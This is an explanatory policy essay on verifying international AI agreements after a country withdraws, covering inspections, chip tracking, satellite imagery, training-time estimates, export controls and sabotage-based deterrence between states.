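If a state leaves an AI agreement or stops complying, the others can still learn roughly how many computers it has and where they are, but they can no longer see most of what those computers are doing. According to MIRI, governments would want to know where AI chips are, how they are used, and what the resulting AI systems can do. Outsiders can partly establish the first without the host's permission, but they mostly need its help to learn the other two.

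Most proposed checks focus on chips because algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing power is necessary and detectable because training a frontier system takes a huge amount of it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some need almost no access to the suspected country, some need its approval, and some rely on rules about advanced hardware.

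### Checks that stop

On-site inspectors can count chips, install tamper-proof cameras and compare a data centre's activity with what its government declared. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. But inspections end when the host refuses entry, as Russia did under New START.

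*Data exchanges* also depend on the host. A government can declare its training runs, and other parties can rerun parts of them to see whether the results match. But they need the code and data to do this, and a departing state will probably withhold both.

Monitoring devices could do much of the inspectors' work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe chips that log their own activity, taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. They expect states could get around all of these until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think external devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would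 need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. They conclude that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that a few years of serious effort could change this.

In the Oxford design, hardware in the data centre produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it. The state later reveals the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Software there checks that the data matches the commitment and complies with the rules, without exposing either side's secrets to the other. A state that leaves can stop revealing its data. A state that only suspends its participation could leave the devices running and keep the data sealed, then prove on its return what it had computed while it was away.

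Shared evaluations of unreleased models need the developer's permission. If a state leaves an agreement, other governments can still test whatever its companies sell or publish. This check comes only after release and misses any model the state keeps for itself.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. The proposals paid more attention to preventing violations at monitored facilities than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. This emphasis is unfortunate for an agreement that has to survive a party's exit, because the remaining parties lose access to that party's monitored facilities first.

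### What outsiders can see from above

Satellites are good at finding large data centres by their cooling equipment, and they can do so without the departing party's cooperation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They cite an image classifier that found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below.

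*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a less confident assessment, finding ordinary satellite images useful for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The two findings are compatible, since it is easier to recognise a data centre in a sample of pictures than to search a continent for one. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis. These limits matter less when the departing party is a superpower, because intelligence agencies probably already know where its large data centres are, as Scher and colleagues point out.

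Ordinary satellite images cannot show which chips are inside a building or what they are computing. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, but only roughly. FAS reports estimates of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. A satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Such images could help show whether a site is operating, but not whether its chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

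Aircraft can take more detailed pictures. Aerial photographs of the Memphis site showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although the permits on offer covered only 15. But a departing state can close its airspace and tell its electricity companies to withhold records that would show the steady, round-the-clock demand typical of a data centre. Outsiders could then monitor power use only by estimating it from the turbines, substations and cooling equipment they can still see.

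A state may also hide its facilities more actively after it leaves. Many arms agreements forbid interference with national technical means, but that duty normally ends with the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than underground or disguised sites on land. They note that large training runs need constant hands-on repairs and that satellites could spot the shipyards and cable-laying vessels at work.

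### Following the chips

Sellers keep their sales records after a buyer leaves an agreement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had matched 15 per cent of the total to particular facilities, but was looking only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work.

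The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips from visible data centres and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. That would still leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips unlocated.

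Smuggling makes the records less reliable. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Governments could put trackers in shipments, and SiliconANGLE (2025) covered unconfirmed reports that American agencies had done so. Nvidia replied that it installs no secret tracking devices. Buyers can refuse monitored chips. The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to Chinese state media, Beijing might balk at Nvidia's H200 chips if the sale terms included monitoring their use.

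Tracking *new* chips is easier, because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the governments that host these companies stay in the agreement, they can track chips and machines from the factory without the departing state's help. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Tracking new chips is probably the strongest remaining check, though it doesn't cover chips a state already has.

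People may still report violations after a party leaves. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An engineer who talks after the exit is helping a foreign government and may go to prison for it. Intelligence agencies can continue as before and might discover almost anything, but other governments can't easily check an agency's claims, so they may disagree about whether a violation has happened.

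| Check | After an exit | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Stops | Chips present and, with enough access, their use | Mostly usable now |
| Declarations and reruns | Stop | Whether a declared run was accurate | Unsolved technical problems |
| Devices in or near chips | Stop if the host removes them | Whether chips did only declared work | Months to years away |
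| Tests of unreleased models | Stop | What the models can do | In use, with developers' consent |
| Satellite images | Continue | Construction and approximate size of large sites | In use |
| Electricity records | Stop | Steady, heavy demand | Usable where suppliers cooperate |
| Sales records | Past records remain | Who bought chips | In use, with gaps |
| Supply-chain tracking | Continues if host governments stay | New chips and chipmaking machines | Feasible with today's few suppliers |
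| Whistleblowers | May continue, at greater risk | Potentially anything | Ready, but reliability unclear |
| Intelligence | Continues | Potentially anything | Established, but reliability unclear |

### How long would a prohibited training run take?

A simple calculation shows how much time the remaining parties have:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

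Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that a run achieves. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them do 4 × 10^19 a second, so a run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. The table compares this with the much lower limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement.

| Chips | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
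|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 42 minutes |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need four years to break the higher limit, so it is not much of a threat. But a cluster too small for satellites to identify could break the lower limit in a month. A stricter limit may be safer if everyone complies, but it is much harder to check from outside.

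Suppose a state with 100,000 chips gives six months' notice of withdrawal and, in breach of the agreement, starts a run of 5 × 10^26 operations the same day. It would finish about five weeks before the notice period ends. With a million chips, it could complete twelve such runs in that period, one after another. If it honoured the notice period instead, the other parties would have six months' warning, but with a million chips it could then finish its first run in about two weeks.

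If the others need 60 days to detect the run and 30 more to agree on a response, they can act 55 days before the 100,000-chip run ends. A million-chip run would have finished about 75 days before they could act. Sixty days may be optimistic, because satellites cannot distinguish a training run from ordinary work in a known data centre. The others would have more time if the state still had to build its data centre, and satellites are good at detecting construction. The fastest construction so far took about four months, which would give them nearly nine months in total for the 100,000-chip run.

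The calculation leaves out much of the work of producing a useful model. Developers run experiments before training and refine the model afterwards, and hardware fails. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, according to Teague and colleagues. But newer chips shorten the time, and chips that are twice as fast halve it.

*Algorithmic progress* could shorten it much further. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. After two years, 100,000 chips would need 16 days for a capability that once took them 145, and the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need 161 days instead of four years.

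*Distributed training* lets a state combine smaller sites. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes work by Google DeepMind that makes such training use bandwidth about 100 times more efficiently. Ten sites of 10,000 chips could then do the 145-day run together, or take 181 days if slower connections reduced their speed by a fifth. But each extra site raises the chance of discovery. If the other parties have a 10 per cent chance of finding any one site, independently of the rest, they have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

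A state that leaves openly may not need to hide anything, because it can redirect data centres the agreement allowed. Plan A would let countries build large amounts of computing capacity while restricting its use for AI research. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, reports Tom Davidson's objection that this adds "dry tinder", because countries could quickly redirect that capacity if the rules broke down. Limiting the number of chips would give more warning, since a state with half as many chips needs twice as long for the same computation.

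According to a reply in the discussion of that post, secret projects can acquire new algorithms more easily than chips. Plan A therefore lets legal computing grow but slows algorithmic research, to keep secret projects relatively weak. The resulting large legal data centres make secret cheating less worrying but an open exit more dangerous. An open exit seems the bigger concern for the United States and China, because their declared facilities would be far larger than anything they could easily hide.

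### Export limits, sanctions and member benefits

Export limits work too slowly to stop a training run on chips a state already has. They can restrict how many more chips it acquires over the following years and how well it replaces old ones, which matters if the dispute is long.

The United States has recently been giving up some of this leverage. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent charge, and in January 2026 the United States issued a rule allowing them (*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*). FDD (2026), a Washington think-tank, says the H200 is six times more powerful than other American chips approved for the Chinese market, and that Beijing has reportedly let Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance buy it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the policy does not appear to be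 changing China's push to make its own chips. That weakens one possible defence of the sales, which is that they keep China dependent on American chips and so make a future threat to cut it off more effective. The chips already delivered would also keep working after a cut-off.

Sanctions can reach companies in other countries, as they did when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department likewise notified companies at home and abroad that advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, were likely to violate American export rules (Lichtenbaum, 2025, *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*). Most other governments have no comparable power over foreign companies, so the remaining parties would lose this tool if the United States left.

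Members could also keep some benefits for themselves, such as access to a shared data centre, safety research or warnings about flaws in AI systems. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, so the remaining parties could pool theirs without new monitoring technology. But they could not take back what a departing state had already learned. A small country might stay for these benefits, but a state with leading AI companies would lose less without them.

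### Threatening sabotage

Sabotage is the only one of these responses that could plausibly interrupt a two-week training run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which each major power refrains from destabilising AI projects because its rivals could sabotage them. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other. The paper says that states already have the means of sabotage, such as cyberattacks, and that it is analysing this situation, not advocating attacks.

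MAIM has a clear advantage when an agreement loses a member, because the threat doesn't depend on that member's consent. The threat may also be technically credible. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that found American data centres open to attack and AI companies unable to protect their models from theft by foreign states.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that something like MAIM may arise by default, but warns that it could escalate. States might start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model, then destroy data centres or chip supply chains. The paper says only that the consequences are "hopefully large enough" to deter violations. It also cites the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences because they could undermine nuclear deterrence. By the same logic, states that relied on MAIM might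 have to leave their data centres vulnerable, which few governments would want to do while criminals and other states were trying to break in.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in other ways too. A government can usually tell that it is under nuclear attack, but it cannot see from outside whether a rival's data centre is training a prohibited model. It might attack a site doing ordinary business, or wait until the training run was over. By then the developer could have copied the model elsewhere, so destroying the building would not destroy it. To act within two weeks, a government would probably need access to its rival's systems in advance, and if the rival discovered that access, it could take it as the start of an attack.

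Plan A is meant to make enforcement less violent. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, rivals would hold kill switches for each other's new data centres or build those centres in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. A government could then destroy its rival's new capacity without striking the rival's territory. However, both countries would have to accept this before any dispute began, and neither is likely to put its most valuable computers where the other could switch them off.

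### If the departing party is the United States or China

If China left an agreement, the remaining countries could withhold chips, memory and lithography machines. This would slow its expansion, particularly if its own factories could not make enough advanced chips. But the United States and its allies have restricted such exports since 2022, so they have fewer new restrictions to threaten. China would also keep the chips it had already bought, smuggled or made.

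If the United States left, the others would have more leverage in theory than in practice. Nvidia designs chips, but TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and the lithography machines it uses come from the Netherlands. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could therefore seriously damage American AI plans. But doing so would also hurt their own companies, and both governments rely on American military support. Taiwan in particular would have to risk that support to enforce an agreement alongside China.

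China has some leverage because American data centres use many Chinese-made generators and transformers. A report covered by TIME warns that China could quietly delay deliveries if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Delays would slow construction and repairs, but training could continue at data centres already in operation.
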